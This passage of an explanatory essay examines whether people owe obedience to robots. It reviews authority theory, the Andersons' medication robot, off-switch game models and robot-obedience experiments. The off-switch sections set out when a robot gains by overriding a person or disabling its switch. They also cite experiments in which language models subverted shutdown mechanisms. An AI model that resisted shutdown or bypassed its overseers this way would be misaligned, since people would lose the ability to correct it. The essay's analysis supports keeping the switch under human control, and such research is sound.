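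Lazar thinks authority also fails when nobody can check it. He imagines a town that decides to appoint 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies each one directly and keeps no record. One of them then tells you to pick up litter you didn't drop. The town did choose her, but she can't prove it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority, and he doubts that her instruction gives you any reason to act.

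It seems equally natural to say that she has the authority but you have an excellent excuse for ignoring her, as you would with a plain-clothes police officer who had lost her badge. The result for you is much the same, and Lazar's practical demand applies either way. He wants an audit trail that shows who made a decision, who authorised them to make it, and so on back to the public. He thinks a reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out whether the system as a whole follows proper rules, though the authorities needn't explain every decision to everyone. Traffic lights pass this test because a highway engineer could explain why the red lasts forty seconds, even if few drivers know. If a robot's own engineers can't say why it issued an instruction, nobody can tell whether it was applying the rule it was given or one it had no right to apply.

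### Accuracy and public acceptance

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) sets three tests for power over other people: what it is for, how it is used, and who holds it. A supplier might argue that its system works very well and that people are happy with it, which would help with the first test. But someone can use power for good ends, and even by fair procedures, without being the right person to have it.

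Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on automated decisions often overlook the question of who is entitled to make them. In an example close to Darwall's financial adviser, you might manage an impulsive friend's money better than she does, but that doesn't entitle you to manage it. They conclude that accuracy, efficiency, fairness and expertise don't make automated power legitimate either. Good results can still justify going along with an illegitimate power. South Africa's apartheid government was illegitimate, but there was an overriding reason to let it enforce the law against murder.

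Public acceptance is even weaker evidence. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that the more a system becomes part of daily life, the less inclined people are to ask whether it should have its power, and automated systems also benefit from looking objective. People thought well of Volkswagen and Enron until the scandals broke. If everyone on Ruth's street does what their care robots say, they may just have got used to it.

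A new machine doesn't always need a fresh vote. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that a company which may already hire and fire people can use software to do it. They worry about cases where automation gives power to somebody new or changes the power itself. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and it gave its developer, Northpointe, an influence over pre-trial detention that the state used to hold. In Ruth's case, the manufacturer may have decided that the robot should telephone her daughter after two missed doses. That seemingly technical setting determines who learns what about Ruth, and neither she nor her doctor asked the manufacturer to choose it.

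The manufacturer could fix this by asking for her consent. Consent works less well when more is at stake, because people often can't avoid the system or don't know how it reaches its decisions. A defendant, for example, can't take his case to a court that uses different software. For such systems, Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation, which gives each citizen an equal say in who holds the power, though they warn that it doesn't guarantee fair results.

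Delegation becomes harder to establish as machines decide more for themselves. A traffic light follows rules that people wrote, so those people hold the authority over drivers. Lazar argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) that an AI system exercises power itself when its decisions affect people in ways that its makers can't foresee and control. He gives the example of a chatbot trained on written principles that overlap and conflict, which leaves most of the interpretation to the chatbot. He doesn't think this makes the system morally responsible. But the less its makers can foresee its instructions, the less sense it makes to call those instructions theirs. Legislatures also give human officials discretion without being able to predict how they will use it, but an official can be held responsible for how she used it.

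Lazar also points out that people can break a law and risk the penalty, whereas software can make refusal impossible unless somebody designs in a way to refuse. Ruth's right to refuse her tablet would mean little if the robot controlled her front door and had no option for refusing.

### A police robot's order

A police robot on a street corner may tell a pedestrian to stop. If an officer is speaking through it from a nearby van, the pedestrian has the same duty to stop as if the officer were standing there. If an officer has closed the street because of a gas leak and posted the robot to turn people back, the robot works much like a traffic light.

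The robot might instead pick the friend out by itself because a statistical model gave her a high risk score. Police usually need grounds to stop someone on suspicion. In the United States, since the Supreme Court's 1968 decision in *Terry v. Ohio*, the officer must be able to point to specific facts that support the suspicion. A score that nobody can explain doesn't meet that requirement, even if the model is right more often than officers are. The police department can't give the robot a power to stop people without grounds, because it has no such power itself. Unless a legislature had validly created a new power for machines, the friend would probably have no duty to stop.

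She may be wise to stop anyway. If the robot is armed, she has much the same reason to obey as a cashier has to hand money to a bank robber. She also can't rule out that an officer has seen a gunman round the corner and is using the robot to warn people. She can stand still, ask whose order it is and complain later, provided that the robot keeps a record and someone at the department is responsible for what it does.

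The robot might belong to a property owner rather than the police. Owens separates an employer's power to direct people from an owner's power over property. A host can tell a guest to leave, or to keep out of a certain room, but can't order him about like a servant. A shopping centre's robot could therefore require Ruth's friend to leave the building, but it couldn't require her to pick up litter. She might be unable to tell it from a police robot at a distance, which is a good reason to require police robots to carry the equivalent of a badge.

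## Formal models of insisting, deferring and switching off

Anyone who puts a robot in charge of reminders must also decide what it should do when people refuse. When Ruth says no at two o'clock, her robot could drop the matter, ask again, tell somebody else or stop her from switching it off. Researchers have modelled these choices mathematically. Their models cover what the robot should do, not what Ruth owes it, but they show when letting a machine insist leaves people better off and when it leaves them worse off.

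### The Andersons' medication robot

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed an early robot of this kind. *Robot Be Good*, their article in Scientific American, describes how they programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran, to find a patient, bring her medicine, remind her to take it and email an overseer if necessary. As far as they knew, it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions.

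The overseer, usually a doctor, first enters five facts: when the dose is due, the most harm that missing it could do, how long that harm takes to develop, the most good the dose could do, and how long that good takes to be lost. The robot then scores its options on the duties to benefit the patient, prevent harm to her and respect her autonomy.

The philosopher W. D. Ross called these *prima facie* duties, meaning that each one normally holds but a stronger one can override it. He gave no rule for settling conflicts between them. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) got a program to learn such a rule from examples in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. They scored each option on each duty from −2, a serious violation, to +2, the fullest satisfaction. Accepting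 a refusal scored +2 for autonomy if the patient's decision was fully autonomous, meaning that he understood the situation and was free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear. Otherwise it scored +1. Trying again always scored −1 for autonomy.

The program learned from four cases. The numbers below are the score for trying again minus the score for accepting, so a positive number means trying again scored higher.

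| Case | Preventing harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man with a probably fatal infection refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +4 | +4 | −3 | Accept |
| A man with a virus refuses a drug that would only ease his symptoms, because of a false rumour | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept |
| A man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself he is healthy | +2 | +2 | −2 | Try again |
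| A depressed man refuses safe surgery that could transform his life by removing a growth from his face | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |

The answers came from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist. The second and third cases differ only in harm, so the program could learn that preventing some harm is enough to justify trying again. The second and fourth differ only in benefit, so it could learn that preventing the loss of a large benefit is enough too. The first man has the most to lose, but his decision is fully autonomous and the health worker must accept it. The program's resulting principle was that the health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or lose a large benefit.

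The principle also gave the accepted answer in the other 14 cases that the scoring system allowed. But most of the ethical judgment goes into assigning the scores, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. For example, somebody still has to decide whether a patient's religious belief is a settled conviction or an irrational fear.

### One refused dose

Suppose Ruth's doctor enters a dose at two o'clock. Missing it could do considerable harm (2 points), which takes eight hours to develop. The dose would also do some good (1 point), and that good is lost over the same eight hours. For simplicity, assume that the harm grows steadily and that the robot rounds it down to a whole number of points.

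| Time | Harm so far | Harm score | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 p.m. | 0 | 0 | Reminds Ruth, who refuses |
| 3 p.m. | 0.25 | 0 | Accepts her refusal |
| 4 p.m. | 0.5 | 0 | Accepts her refusal |
| 5 p.m. | 0.75 | 0 | Accepts her refusal |
| 6 p.m. | 1 | 1 | Emails the doctor |

At six o'clock, emailing scores +1 for preventing harm and not emailing scores −1, a difference of 2. The learned rule requires a difference of at least 1 for the robot to email, provided that autonomy counts against emailing by no more than 2. Benefit alone would have to make a difference of 3, which a dose worth 1 point can never do. The robot would therefore never email anyone about a mild painkiller if missing it did no harm. The trade site AZoRobotics gives the same example of a case in which the Andersons' robot backs off.

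The robot sends the 6 p.m. email only if it treats Ruth's refusal as less than fully autonomous. If her refusal is fully autonomous, autonomy counts against emailing by 3, and under the 2006 rule the robot must accept her refusal however much harm builds up. Her refusal looks fully autonomous, because she knows about the risk of a stroke and would rather be awake for her friend. But the Andersons' principle for the Nao has no condition about full autonomy. They assume that the patient is a competent adult, and the robot challenges her whenever accepting her decision would fail to prevent harm or would severely reduce her welfare. So the robot might report a refusal that a nurse following the earlier rule would have accepted.

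The Andersons later gave their robots more to consider. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes a robot with seven duties and six possible actions, which records "refused medication" as one fact about its situation. In the paper's worked example, warning the patient scores −1 for respecting autonomy and notifying somebody else scores −2. That seems right, since a warning involves only Ruth and the robot. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) tried the approach in a simulated eldercare robot and a real one.

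Other researchers have applied different ethical theories to the same problem. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a machine may need only one duty, to bring about enough expected welfare. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a more difficult patient, who snoozes the first reminder and acknowledges the second, although the robot can see that the tablet is still there.

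All the duties in these programs belong to the robot. They determine when it should press Ruth, but they don't require her to give in. The robot could be right to email at six even if Ruth was within her rights to keep refusing, and the doctor who read the email could still only advise her.

### The off-switch game

The Andersons' robot treats a refusal mainly as something to respect or challenge, but a refusal can also give the robot useful information. For example, Ruth may be saying no because she remembers taking the tablet at noon.

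Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this with a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot has a plan, and U is the plan's value to her, which may be negative. It has three options:

1. It can act, which means carrying out the plan and preventing her from stopping it.
2. It can defer, which means telling her the plan and letting her either allow it or switch the robot off.
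3. It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

Suppose the robot plans to keep reminding Ruth until she takes the tablet. If the dose is still due, the plan is worth +10 to her. If she already took it at noon, the plan gives her a double dose and is worth −20. The robot estimates a 60% chance that the dose is due and a 40% chance that she has taken it.

Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the robot defers and Ruth always remembers correctly, she allows the plan when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6.

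The same holds for any plan. Acting yields E[U], the average of the good and bad outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Deferring to someone who judges perfectly yields E[max(U, 0)], because she keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with 0. This is never less than E[U] or 0, so the robot never does better by acting or by switching itself off. If the plan could turn out either good or bad, deferring is strictly better than both.

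But Ruth might misremember. Suppose she gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, whether or not the dose is due. Deferring then yields 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 from the good plans she allows, minus 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 from the double doses she fails to stop, for a total of +3.2, which is still much better than acting.

### When insisting does better

Now suppose the robot has a sensor in the pill box and is 95% sure that the dose is still due. The values of +10 and −20 stay the same.

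| What the robot does | 60% sure the dose is due | 95% sure the dose is due |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defers, and Ruth never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defers, and Ruth errs 20% of the time | 3.2 | 7.4 |

If Ruth never erred, the robot should still defer. When she errs 20% of the time, acting is worth 8.5 on average and deferring 7.4. Her veto now rarely helps, because the robot offers few double doses, and it often does harm, because she refuses a fifth of the doses she needs. With these payoffs and this error rate, the robot should insist once it is more than about 89% sure that she needs the dose. If it stays 95% sure, it should defer only if Ruth errs less than about 9.5% of the time.

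The result doesn't depend on Ruth being careless about serious mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a person who errs less often as the stakes rise. If Ruth erred 20% of the time when +10 was at stake, their formula would have her err only about 6% of the time when −20 was at stake. Deferring would then be worth about 7.5, which is still less than 8.5. (*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to other kinds of irrational person.)

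The paper also derives a general formula for a robot whose estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is σ²r − |μ|c, where r measures how much more readily the owner allows a plan as its value to her increases, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and its owner is sensible, so the robot should defer. If the robot strongly expects its plan to be good and its owner often stops it for no good reason, the second term is large and the robot should act.

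Their example of a robot that shouldn't defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, since showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. That seems plainly right, but Ruth isn't a toddler, and the case for overriding her depends on two assumptions.

One is that the robot's 95% is accurate. If the sensor is faulty and the true figure is 60%, acting yields −2 when deferring would have yielded +3.2, a loss of 5.2. If the 95% is correct and the robot defers anyway, the loss is only 1.1. So the robot does better to defer if there is more than about a 17% chance that the true figure is 60%. It can't use its own estimate to settle this, because that estimate may be wrong.

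The other assumption is that U includes everything that matters to Ruth. The figures for acting include no deduction for overruling her. If being overruled is in itself a loss to her of more than 1.1, deferring is the better choice even when the robot is right about the tablet. Many people would put the loss much higher, as the legal right to refuse treatment suggests. The calculation also requires an agreed list of errors, as with the 1,000 doses discussed earlier.

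Designers can't avoid the problem by making every robot extremely unsure of itself. Ruth, for example, would soon get rid of a robot so unsure that it asked her permission before every reminder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, extra uncertainty makes a robot more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss is greater if it has many actions to choose from.

### Orders from a person who makes mistakes

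In the off-switch game, Ruth can only allow the plan or stop it. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the person gives an order at every step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot doesn't know what she cares about but can learn it from her orders.

A robot that follows every order can never do better than the person who gives them. Milli and colleagues prove that if the person sometimes errs, a robot can do better by inferring what she wants from her orders and acting on that. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise it becomes less obedient as it learns about her, until it follows her orders only when they are the best ones she could have given.

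The proof assumes that the robot can represent everything Ruth cares about. Suppose it tracks her blood pressure and drowsiness but cannot represent a friend's visit. Every Thursday, when her friend comes, she tells the robot to stop reminding her, and it interprets her order as a mistake. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacked relevant features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that obeyed every order.

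This is one way a robot can be 95% confident and badly wrong. It has learned from every order Ruth has given, but it won't learn about the friend however many more Thursdays pass. Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey its first ten orders, whatever they are, and compare them with what it would have done based on its own model. If the two often differ, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make sure robots "err on the side of obedience".

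### When each side knows something different

Ruth knows how she feels and who is visiting, while the robot may know her blood pressure. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) find that when the person and the machine each have private information, the machine can have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person whose interests it shares.

Their example is a person who wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has a piece of code that works with only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

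| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the person has to answer without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0, the code is worth −1 to her on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2, so she agrees. Over all four combinations, the average is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

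The assistant can do better if it runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the version 2.0 code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. The version 1.0 code does little damage on the wrong system, whereas asking about it would lose the +3.

A natural remedy is to tell the person more, and Garber and colleagues show that this works if she learns everything the robot knows, because a side that knows all that the other knows can make every decision without any loss. So if Ruth's robot reads out her blood pressure and everything else it has measured, it has no reason of this kind to bypass her, provided she reasons well. But telling her only part of it can backfire: Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the person more information, or letting the two sides exchange a limited message, made the best machine defer less often. A warning light on the robot might therefore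 be a poor substitute for the readings.

More recently, researchers have looked for designs that keep people in control. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a person communicates her preferences to a robot, which uses them to estimate what she values. If she is perfectly rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain about what she values, and even then it may disable it.

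A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) sets out a small group of goals that guarantee this in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a framework of this sort by Nayebi, which ranks goals so that a lower one can never outweigh a higher one, and which doesn't need the machine to be unsure what people want. If a working off switch ranked above Ruth's tablets, her robot would leave the switch alone even when it was 95% sure of its plan. In the example above, she would lose 1.1 on average when the robot's estimate was accurate. That loss seems reasonable in exchange for protection when the estimate is inaccurate.

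Whether a robot should honour a request to stop may depend on the situation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines the problem relative to particular circumstances. The toddler's car is an obvious example, and a visitor who tries to switch off Ruth's robot as a joke may be another.

### Why a robot might resist being switched off

Suppose the robot is certain that its plan is worth +10. If it acts, it expects 10. If it defers to Ruth, who errs 20% of the time, it expects only 8, because it treats every refusal as a mistake. It therefore expects to gain 2 by disabling the switch. If Ruth never erred, it would expect 10 either way and have no reason to disable or protect the switch.

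Staying on is a step towards almost any goal a machine might have, so an AI could have a reason to resist being switched off even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", in reply to people who have argued otherwise.

Doubt about the goal removes this incentive only if the robot has to learn from the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If Ruth's robot could find out about the noon dose by counting the tablets in the box, it might do best to disable its switch, count them and then decide.

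*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI systems will usually treat their goals as settled and therefore treat a human override as a setback to those goals. It accepts that the off-switch game is the strongest reply to its argument. It also considers AI researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that training could make systems reliably deferential by rewarding deference and penalising avoiding shutdown. If that is right, resistance would return mainly in situations unlike those in training.

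*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) cites experiments in which some of the most advanced language models occasionally subverted a shutdown mechanism when they had unfinished tasks. The experiments used simple environments, so they show that this can happen but not how common it would be in a robot like Ruth's.

People have a good reason to keep the switch under their own control, because a robot that is certain of its goal has the same incentive to stay on whether the goal is right or wrong. If it would say "Please do not switch me off" in either case, Ruth cannot tell from the plea whether its goal is right. The robots she most needs to stop are the confidently mistaken ones, and they have the most to gain from disabling the switch. So the switch should work without the robot's cooperation, for instance by cutting the power directly.

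If Ruth presses the switch by mistake, she misses some reminders and can turn the robot on again, but if a mistaken robot has disabled the switch, she may not be able to correct the mistake at all. The switch does create some risk, since a visiting grandchild might press it, but Ruth can put it on a high shelf.

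## Experiments on obedience to robots

Even if Ruth has no duty to obey her robot, she may still do everything it tells her to. Researchers have tested how readily people comply with robots, and many of their experiments copy those the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in the early 1960s.

### Milgram's experiment

Milgram told each volunteer that the study was about memory. The volunteer played a teacher and tested a learner in the next room on word pairs. For each mistake, the volunteer had to press the next switch on a machine that supposedly gave the learner electric shocks, from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. If the volunteer wanted to stop, an experimenter in a lab coat answered with up to four scripted prods, beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the volunteer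 still refused, the session ended.

In one version, 26 of 40 volunteers went up to the highest shock, 450 volts, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Milgram also varied who gave the instructions, and from where. When the experimenter left the room and telephoned his instructions, only about a fifth of the volunteers went to 450 volts. When a man who seemed to be another volunteer gave the instructions, 4 of 20 did. In another version, two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on, and nobody reached 450 volts. The shocks were the same each time, so the position of the person asking for them clearly mattered.

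Psychologists still argue about why so many of Milgram's volunteers continued. In Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, everyone who heard the fourth prod, the one most like an order, refused to continue. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think the volunteers were mostly willing helpers who believed in the research. If so, many complied because they wanted to help, which isn't obedience in Wolff's sense.

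### Tedious work

Few ethics boards would now approve Milgram's full procedure, so Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, replaced the shocks with a tedious task. At the University of Manitoba in Canada, they asked participants to rename computer files by hand, changing ".jpg" to ".png", for up to 80 minutes. They said the files were for training a machine-learning system, and told participants three times that they could stop whenever they liked.

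For half of the participants, the experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. For the others, it was a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. Two of the researchers list the experimenter's prods in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). The prods ranged from "Please continue. We need more data" to "The experiment requires that you continue." They did not include Milgram's fourth prod, which told volunteers that they had no choice.

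When a human gave the instructions, 86% of people renamed files for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% when a robot gave them. People argued with the robot and offered it compromises, and some kept going even though they suspected it was broken.

Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, compared different robot bodies on the same task. The small humanoid got 46% of people to work to the end, a disc-shaped Roomba 38%, and a machine that looked like a computer server 50%. The differences were too small to show that the body mattered. (The figures for the human and the small humanoid are the same as in 2013, so they probably come from the same participants and don't confirm the earlier result.)

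Haring and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, measured how long people kept working after they first wanted to stop. Participants searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles while a coach called Alex told them how many they had found. They could ask to move on to a test as soon as they felt ready. The first four times they asked, Alex urged them to practise more, starting with "Please continue with practice" and ending by calling more practice "absolutely essential". The fifth request ended the session without a test. The scores on the screen were made up and always slightly above the pass mark, so participants had some reason to think they were ready.

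Sixty civilians took part in the first study. They practised for another 21.5 minutes on average if Alex was a human, 9.6 minutes if it was a Nao and 9.8 minutes if it was a modified Roomba. Two people ignored the Roomba completely. The second study used 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy. They gave the human 27.6 minutes, the Nao 8.8, the Roomba 11.4 and Baxter, a robot about six feet tall, only 7.8. (Some of the cadets' results had already appeared in a 2019 paper, which shouldn't count as a separate study.)

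Ten extra minutes is a lot, since the civilians had practised for only about nine minutes before they first asked to move on. People also kept finding targets as accurately for the robots as for the human. But no group practised without a coach, so some of the ten minutes may have had nothing to do with the robot. We don't know how long people would have continued if a plain message on the screen had asked them to.

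The human coach in the second study was a fourth-year cadet who outranked the participants, most of whom were in their first year. The cadets worked longer for her than the civilians had worked for a researcher, but they worked for the robots about as long as the civilians had, around nine minutes on average. Their training in obedience seems to have made them more responsive to a superior but not to coaches in general, though this evidence is only suggestive because the two studies differed in other ways.

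Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, repeated the file-renaming experiment in Poland. They found that 75% of people obeyed the human and 63% obeyed Pepper, a humanoid robot. The researchers' university, SWPS, reports that the human or robot spoke up if someone showed reluctance, for instance by pausing for more than ten seconds.

People also worked more slowly for the robot. They averaged 82 seconds per file, compared with 23 seconds for the human, and renamed 224 files instead of 355. If everyone had slowed from 23 seconds per file to 82, they would have renamed about 72% fewer files in the same time, but they renamed only 37% fewer. Perhaps some people almost stopped working for the robot, which would have raised the average time per file. This may have been their way of disobeying the robot without leaving.

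### Electric shocks

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) went back to asking people to hurt someone, using a shortened procedure that stops at the tenth button, or 150 volts. Burger had chosen this limit because the learner in some of Milgram's versions first demands to be let out at that point, and most people who went past it had gone on to the end.

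A professor gave the instructions to 20 people and a robot gave them to another 20. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten buttons. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that one person refused the professor at the seventh button and another at the ninth, and two people refused the robot at the eighth.

Groups of 20 are too small to show that people obey a robot as readily as a professor. By a standard statistical calculation, the true obedience rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction, a range that includes the 12-point gap in the Polish file-renaming experiment. The procedure also leaves little room for a difference to appear, because about 90% of people pressed all ten buttons in an earlier Polish replication with a human experimenter.

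Some participants may not have believed the shocks were real. The researchers screened out people who might know about Milgram's work, but anyone who hears a robot order electric shocks in a university laboratory has some reason to suspect that nobody is getting hurt. Milgram's experiment has the same problem, and using a robot could make it worse.

The result is still disturbing. People might have obeyed the professor somewhat more often in a larger experiment, but most still pressed the buttons when a robot took his place.

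### Odd and embarrassing requests

Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) tested whether people would follow a robot's strange request to throw books into a rubbish bin. People were more likely to do it when the robot was in the room than when they saw it on live video. Haring and colleagues found a weaker effect of the same kind. Their civilians practised for another 15.6 minutes on average when the coach, human or robot, was in the room, and 11.7 minutes when it was on a screen. Ruth might therefore find instructions slightly harder to ignore from a robot beside her chair than from her phone.

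Schneeberger and colleagues (2019) asked people to do up to 18 increasingly embarrassing things, such as galloping like a horse and putting a condom on a banana. The instructions came from either an animated character or a human on a video call. In each case, about 45% of people did all 18, and reported levels of stress and shame were similar. Although the character was not a robot, the result shows that a machine doesn't need a body to get people to do things they would rather not do.

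It's hard to say what compliance means in these cases, because people can comply without believing that the robot is entitled to tell them what to do. Someone who bins a book because a robot asks may assume that the owner no longer wants it. Someone who gallops round a laboratory may think it's funny, or may not want to spoil the experiment.

### Following a robot in a fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) let volunteers see how well a robot worked and then staged a fire. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the 42 volunteers, most of them students, each followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. In some cases, the robot went into the wrong room first and travelled in circles. In others, it stopped moving and a researcher said it had broken down.

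Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building and not to the marked doorway they had come in by. Everyone followed it, including the people who had seen it fail. They began to question it only when it made obvious mistakes during the fire itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way. (Science in Poland says that most people did this, but Georgia Tech, where the researchers worked, says only "some".)

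Following the robot to the back exit may have been reasonable. The familiar route led through the smoke, and a robot that can't find a conference room might still have information about where the fire is. Some volunteers may also have guessed that the alarm was part of the study and followed the robot because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

The volunteers who headed for the dark room are harder to defend. The argument from better judgement was strongest when Ruth followed her robot but overrode its obvious mistakes. Some of these volunteers followed the robot despite an obvious mistake, even though they thought their safety was at stake. In earlier computer simulations without a realistic emergency, people had stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes, so time pressure may be part of the explanation. If Ruth is likely to freeze or panic when something goes wrong, she can't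 rely on herself to notice the robot's worst errors.

### Why the gap between humans and robots varies

These experiments disagree about how much more people comply with a human than with a machine:

| Experiment | Measure | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cormier and colleagues | Renamed files for 80 minutes | 86% | 46% |
| Maj and colleagues | Obeyed while renaming files | 75% | 63% |
| Haring and colleagues, civilians | Extra minutes of practice | 21.5 | 9.7 |
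| Haring and colleagues, cadets | Extra minutes of practice | 27.6 | 9.3 |
| Schneeberger and colleagues | Did all 18 embarrassing tasks | about 45% | about 45% |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Pressed all ten shock buttons | 90% | 90% |

Part of the explanation may be how often people think about stopping. Suppose that when someone seriously considers giving up, a human persuades them to continue 97% of the time and a robot 90%. If everyone considers it once, 97% will finish for the human and 90% for the robot. If everyone considers it ten times, those figures fall to 74% and 35%. A small difference in influence could therefore produce a wide gap over 80 boring minutes and almost none in a short procedure where most people hesitate only near the end.

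This can't be the whole explanation, because Maj and colleagues found a fairly small gap on the same kind of dull task. They used a different robot in a different country, more than ten years later, when people were much more used to talking to machines. Any of these differences could explain the smaller gap, or it could be chance, and nobody has tested them one at a time.

The gap in obedience also depends on the human giving the instructions. It was very wide in Haring's study, where the human coach outranked the cadets, and absent in Schneeberger's, where the human appeared only on a video call. Milgram had already found that people obeyed an experimenter much less over the telephone than in the room. So when people obey a machine as much as a human, it may be because the experiment has weakened the human's authority.

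Making the robot more imposing seems to help less. Baxter was as tall as a person, but the cadets gave it less time than they gave the Roomba. The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* reports that presenting a robot as an authority can even make it less persuasive than presenting it as a peer.

Finally, we can't conclude from the 100% in the fire experiment and the 46% in the file experiment that robots have more authority in emergencies, because people rename files and leave buildings for different reasons. Someone bored with renaming files knows she is bored, and the robot has no better information about that. Someone in a smoky building may not know which exit is safe, so if she follows the robot, she may be treating it as a source of evidence, as she would a sign on the wall.

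### The robot or the researchers

When the Nao told participants "The experiment requires that you continue", it was referring to an experiment that humans had designed. Participants had come to a university and agreed to help human researchers, who then put the robot in charge. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study suggests that you will obey your future robot boss*, Cormier and colleagues also told participants that they were helping the engineering department test a very advanced robot. Participants who wanted to help therefore had a reason to continue, whether or not they thought the robot had a right to give instructions. The researchers suggested that participants might have shifted the authority from the robot to a person.

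A hidden operator in the next room also chose the Nao's movements and replies, some of them on the spot, and a hidden researcher steered the robot in the fire experiment. This human control probably doesn't explain the compliance, since Haring's robots ran on programs and people still obeyed them for about ten minutes. Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no sign that obedience depended on whether people thought the robot was acting by itself. Their results suggested that the robot's perceived status, which the researchers had given it, mattered more.

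In *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (2025), Chang, Rea and colleagues criticize much of the earlier work because a human researcher introduced the robot as an experimenter or a coach, so its authority came from outside the robot. They also mention an android built to look like a famous professor, which got people to shred documents and take a USB key from a hidden box. People obeyed it only because they knew about the professor's achievements and found the android credible.

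People obey a robot less consistently when nobody vouches for it. Chang and colleagues mention that people ignored a robot that asked them to keep a safe distance from each other. In another experiment, a robot that patrolled to stop people from helping themselves to food discouraged some of them, though less effectively than a human who sat there quietly. But when Agrawal and Williams (2018) posted a robot at the exit of a building to redirect people, about 60% obeyed it, although nobody had told them it had any authority. They may have assumed that whoever ran the building had put it there, which would again mean deferring to a person through the robot.

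An experiment could separate these explanations by having a researcher contradict the robot. Halfway through the file renaming, the researcher could come in and say, "We have enough data now, so you can go", while the robot kept asking for more. If almost everyone left, as Milgram's version with two disagreeing experimenters suggests they would, people had been obeying the researchers through the robot. If half stayed, the robot would have some influence that didn't depend on the researchers' support.

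The same question matters at home. If Ruth does what her robot says because she thinks it speaks for her doctor, she will probably stop when her doctor tells her to ignore it. If she is used to doing what the robot says, her doctor may find it harder to change her mind.

### Persuasion by language models

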